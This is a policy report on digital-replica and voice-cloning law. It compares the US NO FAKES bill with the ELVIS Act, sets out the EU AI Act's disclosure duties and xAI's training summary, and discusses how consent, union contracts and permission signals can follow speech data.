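The NO FAKES bill would give everyone in the United States similar protection against digital replicas. Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, introduced the current version on 20 May 2026. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), the amended text that came out of committee on 24 June, would give each individual the right to authorise the use of a digital replica of their voice or visual likeness. A replica would have to be "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic" and readily identifiable as the person. The bill therefore would not cover the Johnny Cash tribute singer, whom the ELVIS Act probably covers.

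The right would last for ten years after death, and heirs who kept using the voice or likeness could renew it every five years, up to 70 years after death. Heirs of people who died long ago could register within 90 days of the law taking effect. Elvis Presley's heirs could therefore keep the right until 2047.

Under the NO FAKES bill, liability would begin when someone makes a replica available to the public. *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, from the law firm Holland & Knight (Donaldson, 2026), describes the bill as also covering people who "produce" a replica, but the liability clause does not include private production. The bill, like Denmark's proposal, would therefore probably not cover a clone that someone only plays over the phone. Posting the clone online would break the law, even if it were labelled as AI.

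One clause would exempt a person from liability for a replica whose resemblance to somebody is "purely coincidental", but only if that somebody has no public recognition or their voice has no commercial value. If Google's podcast host sounds like Greene by accident, this clause would probably not help Google, because Greene is a well-known broadcaster. Google could still argue that it did not know it was using his voice. The clause therefore gives famous people a stronger claim against accidental sound-alikes than *Midler* did, and the burden would fall partly on actors who naturally sound like them.

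### Tools under the federal bill

The bill would make someone liable for supplying a product or service if any of the following is true:

- its primary design is to produce unauthorised replicas of one or more specifically identified people;
- it has only limited commercial use apart from that;
- the supplier, or a partner acting with the supplier's knowledge, markets it for that purpose.

A supplier whose product passes all three tests would be protected from liability for replicas that the product's users make public. A press release from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), shows that OpenAI and YouTube support the bill, and this protection is probably one reason. The protection would also give Suno a much better defence against a federal claim by Presley's estate than Suno has under the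 ELVIS Act.

| Activity | ELVIS Act | NO FAKES bill |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a general speech model | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Running a cloning service open to any voice | Probably not covered, unless it offers a named person's voice | Not covered, unless the service is marketed for copying named people |
| Sharing a model fine-tuned on one singer without her permission | Covered if the supplier knows | Covered if the supplier knows |
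| Training on someone's recordings | Not covered | Not covered |
| Publishing real recordings as a dataset | Possibly covered | Not covered, because they are not replicas |

David Israelite, head of the National Music Publishers' Association, supports the bill but says in the same press release that "protections against unlicensed training" are still needed.

### Limits on licences

Tennessee lets people sell their right. Under the federal bill, a living person could only license it and could not lose it to creditors in bankruptcy. A licence would be valid for at most ten years, and it would have to be in writing, be signed by the person and include a "reasonably specific description" of how the licensee intends to use the replica.

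A licence for someone under 18 could last at most five years, would end when they turned 18, and would need a court's approval. Union agreements that cover digital replicas would be exempt from all these rules, presumably because a union can negotiate better terms than one actor could.

These limits would have helped the actors in the Lovo case. Fiverr's standard terms were neither limited to ten years nor specific about replicas, so a company could not rely on such terms as a licence to clone an actor.

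The bill has two large gaps, however. It would not apply to conduct that an earlier contract covers, so it would not help a narrator who signed away her voice in 2022. It would also let a licensee keep using replicas made during the licence after it ended, if the terms allowed it. An advertiser could make 500 commercials with an actor's cloned voice in the tenth year of a licence and still broadcast them ten years later.

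### Takedowns and counter-notices

A person who finds an unauthorised replica of themselves online could send the platform a notice identifying it. To keep its protection from liability, the platform would have to remove the replica as soon as "technologically and practically feasible". Sites built around users' uploads would also have to remove later copies that match the original's digital fingerprint. The bill lets each platform choose a fingerprinting method, and a cryptographic hash would qualify. A hash changes completely if someone alters a single byte, so a clip trimmed by a tenth of a second would no longer match. Platforms would have no general duty to look for replicas.

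The victim could also ask a court clerk for a subpoena requiring the platform to identify an anonymous uploader. The clerk would issue it if the paperwork was in order, without a judge first deciding whether the material was unlawful.

The 2026 version lets the uploader contest a removal. The law firm Manatt, in *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, calls this the most significant change, since earlier drafts gave uploaders no formal way to object. If the uploader sends a counter-notice, the platform may restore the material after at least 14 days unless the complainant sues first.

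However, the bill would demand more of the uploader than of the complainant. The complainant could sign the notice electronically, while the uploader would have to sign the counter-notice by hand in front of a notary, give an address and accept the authority of a federal court. The Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, a summary from the adult industry's trade association, points out that copyright law accepts an electronic signature on a counter-notice. False statements would cost either side at least $25,000 per notice, and a complainant who did not consider in good faith whether an exception applied would count as having lied knowingly. These penalties would deter careless complaints only if the uploader could afford to sue.

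### Damages and state laws

The NO FAKES bill would let a successful claimant choose a fixed sum if it exceeded their losses and the defendant's profits. A private individual would owe $5,000 for each work containing the replica. A company that is not an online platform would owe $25,000 per work, as would a platform that had tried in good faith to follow the rules. A platform that had not tried could owe $5,000 for every copy or showing, up to $750,000 per work. For an ordinary person, this would be a major improvement on Tennessee law. A teacher whose former pupil posted three fake videos of her, for example, could claim $15,000 without proving that she had lost any money.

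The NO FAKES bill would displace state claims about digital replicas in expressive works such as songs and films, except under statutes and judge-made law that existed on 2 January 2025. The ELVIS Act would therefore survive, including its provision on tools. So would state laws on sexually explicit or election-related replicas, whenever they were passed. But a state that copied the ELVIS Act now could not apply its version to songs. Older judge-made rules like *Midler* are less certain to survive, since the exception covers only claims "regarding a digital replica" and no court had digital replicas in mind in 1988.

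### The dispute in the Senate

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill by a unanimous voice vote on 18 June, although some senators were concerned about its effect on lawful speech. On 30 September Blackburn tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block by objecting. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), drawing on Politico's reporting, he asked whether the law could apply to AI videos like those President Trump shares, or to satire from *The Onion*. Cruz had voted for the bill in committee and offered to work on it with Blackburn.

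Blackburn replied that the bill does not threaten free speech and is a tool against online scams. Coons said the bill had been through hearings, technical advice and committee amendments and was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Cruz objected again on 17 November.

The sponsors have a good answer to the *Onion* example if the question is how a court would finally rule. The bill exempts news, commentary, criticism, satire and parody, as well as documentaries and biographical works that do not pass as authentic recordings. Sexually explicit replicas get none of these exemptions. But Coons's point about procedure does not address the objection about speech, and Blackburn's example of scams does not show that satire would be safe in practice. A platform that received a complaint about a satirical video would risk damages by leaving it up and almost nothing by removing it.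 The satirist would then need a notary to get the video restored, perhaps weeks after it had stopped being topical.

The committee could reduce this risk without weakening the right, for example by allowing electronic signatures on counter-notices or by requiring platforms to restore material when nobody sues, which is optional under the current bill. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors would have to introduce it again.

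## What must developers disclose under the EU AI Act?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains two sets of disclosure duties that affect voices and faces. Under Article 50, companies must mark synthetic speech, images and video, and tell the public about deepfakes. Under Article 53, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Neither article requires companies to ask anyone's permission. The duties also apply to American and Chinese companies that offer their products in the EU.

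### Marking synthetic voices and faces

Article 50 sets different duties for the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If an advertising agency makes a radio commercial with a voice-cloning service, the service is the provider and must mark the audio as AI-generated in a form that software can read. The agency is the deployer and must disclose that the audio is artificial if the commercial is a deepfake.

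The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A commercial in a real actor's cloned voice would normally qualify. If the agency uses an invented voice that resembles nobody, it probably does not have to tell listeners that the voice is AI-generated, although the file still needs the mark.

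Providers must mark AI-generated content, but AI News' *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force* explains that the mark has to be effective only "as far as this is technically feasible" and that light editing does not trigger the duty. Removing hiss from an actor's recording would need no mark, but replacing her sentences with generated ones would. For deepfakes in films, satire and other evidently creative work, the text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page requires disclosure only in a way that does not spoil the work. A film-maker could presumably do this in the credits. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a man who clones his neighbour's voice for a prank call does not have to disclose it.

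The European Commission published a code of practice on marking AI-generated content on 10 June 2026. The code is voluntary, but Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). A company that uses another method has to show that the method is equally robust, which AlgeriaTech considers harder than following the code (*The Rule That Forces AI Outputs into the Open*). The first draft, from December 2025, combined information attached to the file with an imperceptible watermark in the content. Attached information usually disappears when someone plays a clip and records it again, while a watermark may survive because it is part of the sound.

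A mark shows that AI generated a voice, but not whose voice the AI copied or whether that person agreed. A commercial made under an actor's licence and one made with a stolen clone could carry identical marks. A mark could still help a victim prove part of a claim. When Kenjiro Tsuda sued TikTok in Japan, TikTok called the narrator's voice generic and any resemblance subjective. A mark would have settled whether the voice was synthetic, but Tsuda would still have had to show that it copied his.

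A new rule outside Article 50 makes replication consent a legal requirement for sexual content. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Article 50 does not stop a company from publishing a deepfake of someone who refused, as long as the company labels it, although other laws might.

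### Which speech and video models count as general-purpose?

Article 53 covers only general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that meets this rough test still does not qualify if it can do only a narrow range of tasks.

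The Commission gives the example of a model trained only to turn text into speech, using 10²⁴ operations. Although that is ten times the threshold, the model is not general-purpose because it can do only a narrow range of tasks. The Commission reaches the same conclusion about models trained only to transcribe speech or to generate music from prompts that include lyrics. A model may count as narrow even if it can clone any voice. Voicebox, F5-TTS and Suno's song generator therefore probably fall outside Article 53.

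Many speech models would also fall below the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with one billion parameters on ten million hours of speech, which it has converted into 25 audio tokens, or small units of sound, per second. That makes 9 × 10¹¹ tokens. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 10⁹ × 9 × 10¹¹ = 5.4 × 10²¹

This is about 5 per cent of the threshold. The developer would need roughly four times as many parameters and five passes through the data to cross it.

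Voice assistants that can hold a conversation are likely to qualify as general-purpose AI models, because they answer questions and reason as well as speak. Large text-to-video models are also likely to qualify, since the Commission's test names text-to-video. It is less clear whether a model that only animates portraits qualifies. The Commission does not discuss such models, but they resemble its examples of excluded models, which only sharpen images or fill in missing parts.

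Someone who adapts an existing model becomes the provider of a new one only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training computation, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The "professional clones" in *Alania-2* took about two minutes of training on one graphics processor, so making one would fall far below that threshold. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of Article 53's requirements, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content.

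Companies that sell synthetic narration, which compete most directly with voice actors, must mark their models' output but may never have to describe the recordings they trained on.

### What the copyright policy and summary must contain

The copyright policy has to explain how the developer complies with EU copyright law, including how it finds and respects rights owners' reservations against automated analysis of their work. This gives little protection to a narrator whose publisher owns the rights to her audiobooks, because the publisher decides whether to make a reservation. The developer does not have to publish the policy.

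The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains a form that every provider of a general-purpose model must fill in and publish. The form begins with the names of the provider and the model, the model's release date, the languages in the data and the date of the newest data.

xAI makes the Grok voice assistant. In xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Voice* (2026), dated 29 July, the company filled in the form for a model called Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0.

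| Field | What the provider must give | xAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of audio | Under 10,000 hours, 10,000 to 1 million, or over 1 million | Over 1 million hours |
| Amount of video | The same three ranges | Under 10,000 hours |
| Public datasets | Names of large ones and a description of the rest | Common Voice, LibriSpeech, VoxPopuli and Fleurs; "other publicly available sources" |
| Data licensed from rights owners | Yes or no, and the type of data | No |
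| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a description | Conversations on various topics, recorded in clean conditions; no names |
| Material from the web | Crawlers and their behaviour, dates, types of site, and the domains that supplied the most | xAI Web Crawler, January 2024 to June 2026; types of site but no domains |
| Users' data | Whether it includes interactions with the AI or with other services | Interactions with the AI, yes; other services, no |
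| Synthetic data | The models that generated it | xAI's own models, including Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 |
| Other sources | A description | Conversations that people recorded for xAI, and simulated ones |
| Copyright opt-outs | Measures to respect them | Respects instructions on websites and X users' opt-outs |
| Illegal content | Measures to remove it | Filters, keyword rules and classifiers |

A provider must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3 per cent of the public data of that type used in training. It must also list the top 10 per cent of website domains, ranked by how much content it took from each. Smaller companies can list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

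### What a voice actor could learn from xAI's summary

A volunteer who reads for LibriVox could learn the most. LibriSpeech consists of about 1,000 hours of LibriVox readings and comes with a public list of readers, so she can check for her name. If she is listed, there is a good chance that xAI used her voice, although xAI does not say whether it used the whole dataset.

The summary also weakly suggests that most of the audio came from outside public datasets. If xAI named LibriSpeech because its roughly 1,000 hours passed the 3 per cent mark, the public audio datasets together came to at most about 33,000 hours (1,000 ÷ 0.03), or around 3 per cent of a total of more than a million hours. But xAI may simply have listed well-known datasets.

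A professional narrator learns that xAI had no licensing deals with rights owners, so her publisher did not license her audiobooks for this model. xAI could still have obtained them through the web crawler or a private dataset, but it does not list the websites or data suppliers for her to check. An actor who sold recordings through a freelance site, as Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage did, might wonder whether the conversations "recorded in clean and high quality environments" include hers, but she cannot find out who supplied them.

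In its disclosure form, xAI lists clips from X among its training material and says that it does not train on data from users who have opted out, so opting out is worthwhile for anyone who posts demo reels there. Elsewhere in the form, xAI answered "no" when asked whether it trained on data from its other services. It may regard X posts as public web data, or X as a separate service, but a reader who saw only that answer would get the wrong impression that xAI does not train on clips from X.

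xAI also wrote that audio data "is packaged for" several tasks, including speaker recognition. This may only describe what the public datasets are useful for. But a lawyer bringing a claim under Illinois's voiceprint law would certainly want to ask about it.

### Does disclosure make other rights usable?

Open Future (2024), a European think tank, argued before the template existed that people need information about training data for many legitimate reasons, including to enforce their rights. The Commission accepts that people need it to enforce data protection rights as well as copyright. A person cannot easily object under the GDPR to the use of her recordings if she does not know which companies to ask.

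A summary published for the EU could also be useful in lawsuits in the United States, including as evidence in Illinois. Google and Meta asked judges to dismiss voice actors' claims, arguing that the actors had offered no facts to show that their recordings were in the training data. If a developer had to name a podcast site as one of its main sources, the hosts of podcasts on that site would have at least one such fact.

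Developers have a reason to keep their training-data summaries vague. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* points out that disclosures may expose developers to legal claims elsewhere. It also questions how useful the summaries will be for enforcing rights, since the burden of proof stays with the person bringing the claim.

Even a properly completed form would leave large gaps. A domain list might include a video site without identifying any of its millions of videos, and an actor's own website with a few demo clips is unlikely to be in the top 10 per cent. The ranges are also so broad that *dots.tts*, with 1.5 million hours, and Fish Audio S2, with more than 10 million, would fall in the same one.

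The licensed data field in the Commission's disclosure form is the least useful one for voice actors, because the provider states only whether it licensed data and what type. The Commission reasons that rights owners already know about the deals they have signed. But a narrator whose publisher sells her audiobooks to a developer has the strongest reason to ask whether her contract allowed it, and she cannot learn of the sale from the form.

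Developers have also not filled in the form properly. In August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had listed the specific websites it crawled. The lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, also keeps a running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, which later reached 80 summaries, along with 46 models that the lab thinks need a summary but for which it found none. The 46 include Google's Veo 3.1 and OpenAI's Sora 2, which generate video, and Amazon's speech model Nova 2 Sonic.

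The group gives each summary one grade for transparency and one for usefulness. Grok Voice received C+ and C, which puts it in the upper half of the list. ByteDance's video model Seedance 2.5 received C and D+. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the grading method as a set of 242 checks. The method treats optional fields as mandatory to reward developers who disclose more, so a low grade does not prove that a company broke the law.

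Developers can disclose their training sources well. Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland, received grades of A and A+, though its developers have less to lose by naming their sources because it is a public project. OpenAI discloses far less. Its *GPT-5.2 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* names one large public dataset, the text in Common Crawl, and mentions "speech or audiovisual datasets" without naming any.

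The summaries are therefore most useful to an actor who finds a dataset she knows she is in, because she can ask the developer about it or take the information to a lawyer. Someone whose recordings came from the web or a private supplier will usually learn nothing about them. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers answer requests about websites they have left off their lists. A legal duty to answer such requests would help voice actors more than a longer public summary, particularly if it also covered private datasets.

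### Dates, fines and enforcement

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law separate from the proposal to change the GDPR. The amendments gave providers of existing systems until 2 December to start marking their output (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). They did not delay the duty to disclose deepfakes.

| Duty | Applies from |
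|---|---|
| Disclosing deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking output, systems released on or after 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking output, older systems | 2 December 2026 |
| Copyright policy and training summary, models released on or after 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Copyright policy and training summary, older models | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual content | 2 December 2026 |

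Every duty in the table is now in force except those for models released before August 2025. Content already in circulation before 2 August 2026 does not need a mark, but the Commission recommends adding one where feasible, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

A company that breaks the rules on marking, deepfakes, copyright policies or summaries can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for breaking one of the Act's bans is €35 million or 7 per cent. National authorities generally enforce Article 50, while the Commission's AI Office enforces Article 53. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports that the amendments give the AI Office a role in supervising systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office could therefore oversee both xAI's training summary and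 the marks on Grok's speech. A company that sells only text-to-speech would normally answer to a national authority.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the office had contacted dozens of companies by 1 September. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she did not name the companies. The AI Accountability Lab says the office is also investigating compliance with the summary rules. None of these accounts mentions a fine.

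The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly and order changes, but it will not check whether the developer used a particular recording. An actor who wants to know that would still have to ask the developer, go to court or rely on a technical test of the model.

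## What should a consent say, and how can it follow the data?

To respect people's wishes, a developer needs to know what each speaker agreed to. Speech datasets rarely include that information, even when the speakers gave their recordings away willingly. For example, the audiobook readings in Kim and colleagues' cloning experiments passed through several organisations before anyone trained a voice-cloning model on them.

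### From a volunteer's reading to a voice-cloning model

LibriVox puts its volunteers' readings in the public domain. LibriVox's *Copyright and Public Domain* says anyone can then use the files "however they wish", including for profit and without credit. It gives examples ranging from CDs sold on eBay to background sound in a pornographic film, and warns volunteers, "You really have to let go!" None of its examples involves training a model or generating new speech in a reader's voice.

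Researchers at Facebook made the first large copy. Kahn, Rivière and colleagues (2019), in *Libri-Light*, describe downloading more than 60,000 hours of English readings by 7,439 people for research on speech recognition. They converted the files to another audio format and gave each reader an ID number. For each file they recorded the title, speaker's ID, genre, amount of background noise and where the speech starts and stops, but not what the reader had permitted.

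In *Libriheavy* (2023), Kang, Yang and colleagues at the Chinese company Xiaomi matched these recordings to the text of the books and cut them into clips of 2 to 30 seconds. This collection was also for speech recognition, and each clip still has a speaker ID. *Multi-modal Adversarial Training for Zero-Shot Voice Cloning* (2024) describes a voice-cloning model trained on Libriheavy and a smaller collection of studio-quality speech. Its developers removed almost 7 per cent of Libriheavy because the transcripts handled numbers badly.

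Copyright doesn't prevent any of these steps, because the volunteers gave theirs up, but the purpose changed. Speech recognition only turns a voice into text. The 2024 model imitates voices, and a user could give it a clip of a LibriVox reader as the reference sample. A volunteer who released her reading of a Jane Austen novel has not given replication consent. It is less clear whether she gave training consent, because "however they wish" is very broad but few volunteers would probably have had voice models in mind.

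The volunteers disagree. In *Synthetic voices from Librivox recordings*, an older discussion among them, one writes that knowing what "public domain" means is different from facing its practical implications, while another would be pleased if somebody made money from his readings. In 2024 the maker of a free game based on Plato's dialogues told five readers that he had already cloned their voices for it. One was glad to have been useful, but another volunteer asked whether a public-domain release gives up the rights in a person's voice for any purpose, forever.

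*HEAR Who Said What* (2026), a study of how models follow conversations, takes the cautious view that neither a dataset licence nor a copyright licence is consent to voice cloning. The researchers had cloned voices from existing collections without asking the speakers, so they released the synthetic audio only for approved, non-commercial research.

When they built their collection, Kahn and colleagues could easily have left out readers who objected, if there had been a list of them. They did remove everyone who appeared in the test recordings of LibriSpeech, an earlier collection, so that nobody would test a model on voices from its own training data.

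### What a consent has to settle

A usable consent answers eight questions:

- Whose voice is it, and is that person the one giving permission?
- Does the permission cover training, replication or both?
- For what purposes may the recipient use the recordings?
- How long does the permission last?
- What does the speaker earn, and does payment continue while the model is in use?
- May the recipient pass the recordings, or a model made from them, to somebody else?
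- How can the speaker withdraw?
- After a withdrawal, what happens to models that the recipient has already trained?

It is easy to ask the wrong person for consent, because the person recorded often does not own the recording. Writer Beware's *Findaway Voices, Machine Learning, and the New Rights Frontier* (2023) describes how an audiobook distributor asked rights holders to let Apple use their files for machine learning without payment. Most narrators were not rights holders, and their agreement with the distributor did not mention machine learning. *Alania-2* was trained on YouTube videos under Creative Commons licences, which the uploader chooses, and a guest in one of those videos may not know about the licence.

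A consent also needs to state a specific purpose. The two actors in the Lovo case could sue for breach of contract largely because they had asked what the buyers wanted the recordings for.

The question contracts most often leave out is what happens after a speaker withdraws consent. Withdrawal under the GDPR does not make earlier training unlawful, so a developer will probably keep using a finished model unless the contract gives the speaker further rights. For example, it could require the developer to leave her recordings out of the next version, delete any clone of her voice within 90 days or retire the model by a fixed date.

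### What the actors' union has negotiated

SAG-AFTRA, the main American union for screen and voice performers, has separate contracts with different industries, and their rules on training differ widely.

The strictest union contract covers commercials made between April 2025 and March 2028. A producer must give the performer a "reasonably specific description" of how it will use a digital replica and get signed consent, normally at least 48 hours ahead (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). The performer earns at least one and a half session fees for each commercial in which the replica performs, plus the usual fees for broadcasting it. The producer must delete every copy of the replica within 90 days of losing the right to keep it, and certify the deletion in writing.

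The same contract leaves consent to replication with the performer, but it forbids producers to train generative AI on members' performances, or let anyone else do so, without the union's consent. To create an artificial performer by typing a real performer's name into a generative system, a producer needs that person's consent and must pay at least a session fee. For actors in commercials, this would settle the kind of dispute that musicians are having with Suno.

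The film and television contract, which runs from July 2026 to June 2030, is much weaker on training. Screen Daily reported that members ratified it with 91.4 per cent in favour. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) explains that a studio must notify the union when it licenses performances for training, and must meet to discuss the licence if the union asks. These duties apply only when an unaffiliated company pays for the licence to train a commercial system open to the public. A studio that trains its own internal model, or gives the footage to a sister company, does not have to notify the union under this clause.

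SAG-AFTRA told members in its *FAQs on AI*, written about the previous contract, that it could not get a ban on training because the courts had not settled whether training requires consent. The studios have since agreed to give notice of training but not to allow a veto.

The film contract is stronger on replicas. From July 2027, studios will need consent to dub a performance into another language with a replica, which they could previously do without asking. They also may not use a replica during a strike if the use needs consent and the performer could refuse to work.

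The video game agreement lasts until October 2028. According to the law firm FKKS's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, performers give consent in a separate document or a specially signed rider. Companies must tell them whether a replica will speak freely, as a chatbot does, and whether it will use profanity or racial slurs. Companies pay by the line, counting about ten words as one line, and report their use of replicas within 90 days of a game's release. Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* reports that once a company has built a replica into a game to generate speech in real time, the performer can't revoke consent during a strike.

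The clearest example of a contract for training comes from Ethovox, a company founded by the voice actor Cissy Jones. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reaches Deal on AI Protections With Digital Replica Company Ethovox* reports that performers receive session fees and then a share of revenue for as long as the company's general voice model is in use. Individual voices are not meant to be recognisable in that model.

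According to SAG-AFTRA's (2024) summary of the agreement, Ethovox must send the union a list of the performers in the model, with their shares, within 60 days of adding them. If another company takes over, all the performers' consent lapses until the union accepts that company's promise to keep the same terms. Such a clause would have helped Lovo's actors, since a bankruptcy trustee may sell any voice models Lovo still has.

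### State laws on replica contracts

Two state laws protect performers who negotiate alone. California's *Labor Code section 927*, as published by Public.Law, makes a clause allowing a digital replica unenforceable for new performances from 2025 onwards if three conditions are all met: the replica would do work the person would otherwise have done in person, the contract does not describe the intended uses with reasonable precision, and neither a lawyer nor a union negotiated for the person in the way the law requires.

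Suppose a narrator signs a contract that lets a publisher use "a digital version of her voice in any project". If nobody represented her, the publisher can't enforce that clause to replace her. The clause would be valid if her lawyer had negotiated it and the commercial terms were clear and conspicuous. Even without a lawyer, it would be valid if it named the 12 audiobooks that the clone will read. The law therefore restricts vague contracts signed without advice. It sets no minimum price or maximum term, whereas the NO FAKES bill has a ten-year limit.

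New York's law, in the New York State Senate's *Contracts for the creation and use of digital replicas* (2025), follows the same pattern but defines a replica differently. Its test, given in FindLaw's *New York Consolidated Laws, General Obligations Law*, is whether a layperson could readily tell the simulation from the real voice or likeness. California's test is whether the copy is highly realistic and readily identifiable as the person. A good clone that sounds slightly robotic might count as a replica in California but not in New York.

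Neither law limits clauses about training. California's bill originally did, as LegiScan's *Bill Text* shows, but the legislature removed that part before passing it. A single vague sentence can still give a publisher permission to train on everything a narrator records.

### Common Voice: willing speakers and an irrevocable licence

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, created Common Voice so that volunteers could donate speech for building voice technology. The volunteers know their recordings are for training, whereas most LibriVox readers did not know theirs would be used that way. Kahn and colleagues counted 2,900 hours in 37 languages in 2019, and by 2024 Common Voice had over 30,000 hours in more than 100 languages.

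Mozilla releases the Common Voice recordings under CC0, a permanent waiver of copyright that lets anyone reuse a work for any purpose. CC0 also waives the contributor's own publicity and privacy rights in an "image or likeness" shown in the work, which few people would expect from a copyright document. It is unclear whether this covers a voice, and even less clear whether it covers new speech that a model generates in that voice. Still, a company that cloned a Common Voice volunteer's voice could argue that the volunteer had waived these rights, an argument it would not have against most people. Mozilla asks people who download the data not to try to identify the speakers, but copies can easily reach people who never saw that request.

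Mozilla can leave a volunteer's clips out of later releases of Common Voice, but earlier copies remain in use. *ParsVoice* (2025), a Persian collection taken from audiobooks, promises the same limited remedy to "rights holders", which may not include every narrator. *AudioTrust* (2025), a set of safety tests for audio models, draws most of its speech from Common Voice, but for its tests of voice-based authentication it recorded volunteers who had explicitly agreed to research use.

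| Agreement | Training | Replication | How permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercials, to March 2028 | The union must consent | Signed consent to a specific description | Deletion within 90 days of the agreed period; suspension during strikes |
| Film and television, to June 2030 | The union receives notice of some paid licences | Consent, including for dubbing from July 2027 | Strikes block uses that need consent |
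| Ethovox | Performers consent, with fees and a revenue share | Not part of the general model | Consent lapses on a transfer until the union approves |
| Common Voice | Open to anyone | Unclear | Cannot be revoked; later releases can omit clips |
| LibriVox | Open to anyone | Not mentioned | Cannot be revoked |

### Attaching permission to a file

*VoiceAssistant-Eval* (2025), a test for voice assistants, forbids people to train models that reproduce identifiable speakers without documented consent, but it releases its data under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with it. Somebody who sees only the licence would not learn of the restriction. Several systems try to prevent this by recording permission in a form that software can read.

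Content credentials are signed records that a camera, editing program or publisher adds to a file. An industry coalition called C2PA maintains the main standard. A companion specification lets the signer mark four uses as allowed, not allowed or constrained: data mining, training generative models, training other models, and inference, which means giving the file to a finished model. It has no field for replicating a person's voice or face. The inference field comes closest, because it covers giving a model a sample to copy, but a speaker who forbids inference also forbids automatic captions.

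The signature depends on a hash of the file, so if every LibriVox reader had signed their recordings, the credentials would have failed when Kahn and colleagues converted the format, well before Kang and colleagues cut the audio into clips. Publishers can also hide a watermark in the sound that links to the original record, but a two-second clip leaves little room for one.

Website owners can use a simpler tool, robots.txt, a text file that lists which parts of a site automated crawlers should avoid. With two lines, an owner can ask OpenAI's crawler to stay out of a folder of audio. The request applies only to that site, so it does not cover a fan's copy of a recording posted elsewhere. A podcast guest also has no control over what the host's site requests.

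An opt-out registry collects objections in one place. Spawning, a company founded by artists, built the best-known one. In 2023 the company reported that people had used the registry to withdraw 80 million works from the training of an image model, Stable Diffusion 3. The registry mostly identified works by their web addresses, so it could miss a repost. A registry of people would avoid that problem, but it would need a way to match new recordings to registered voices, which would create a privacy problem.

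| Signal | After re-encoding | After clipping | After reposting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content credential | Breaks or disappears | Breaks or disappears | Often removed by the platform |
| Credential backed by a watermark | May survive | Less reliable in short clips | May survive |
| robots.txt | Irrelevant once the file has left the site | Irrelevant | Does not cover the new address |
| Registry of web addresses | Works only if the address is known | Works only if the address is known | Misses the new address |
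| Speaker ID linked to a permission record | Survives | Survives | Survives if the compiler keeps it |

In the United States, no general law makes developers obey any of these signals. In a suit by the publisher Ziff Davis against OpenAI, a federal judge held in 2025 that robots.txt is not a technical lock, so ignoring it does not break the law against bypassing such locks. In the EU, a developer that ignores a rights owner's valid reservation loses the copyright exception for automated analysis, even if its speech model is too narrow to fall under Article 53 of the AI Act. But a LibriVox reader who has given up her copyright cannot make such a reservation.

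The speaker ID in the last row is the only item that stayed with LibriVox readers through both datasets. Linking it to a record of what each reader had agreed to would be enough for their consent to follow the data.

### One withdrawal, three datasets

Suppose a narrator, Ana, gives an archive seven and a half hours of speech, about the average per reader in LibriHeavy. The archive stores this record and publishes its address with her ID:

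| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Speaker | ID 417; the archive checked her identity on a video call |
| Recordings | 14 files, each listed with its hash |
| Training | Allowed for speech recognition and speech generation |
| Replication | Not allowed |
| Term | 10 January 2026 to 31 December 2028 |
| Payment | A fixed fee, and a share of licence income |
| Onward transfer | Allowed if the recipient registers, accepts these terms and keeps the ID |
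| Withdrawal | By online form; recipients have 30 days to act |
| Models already trained | May stay in use; later versions must leave her out |
| Status | Active |

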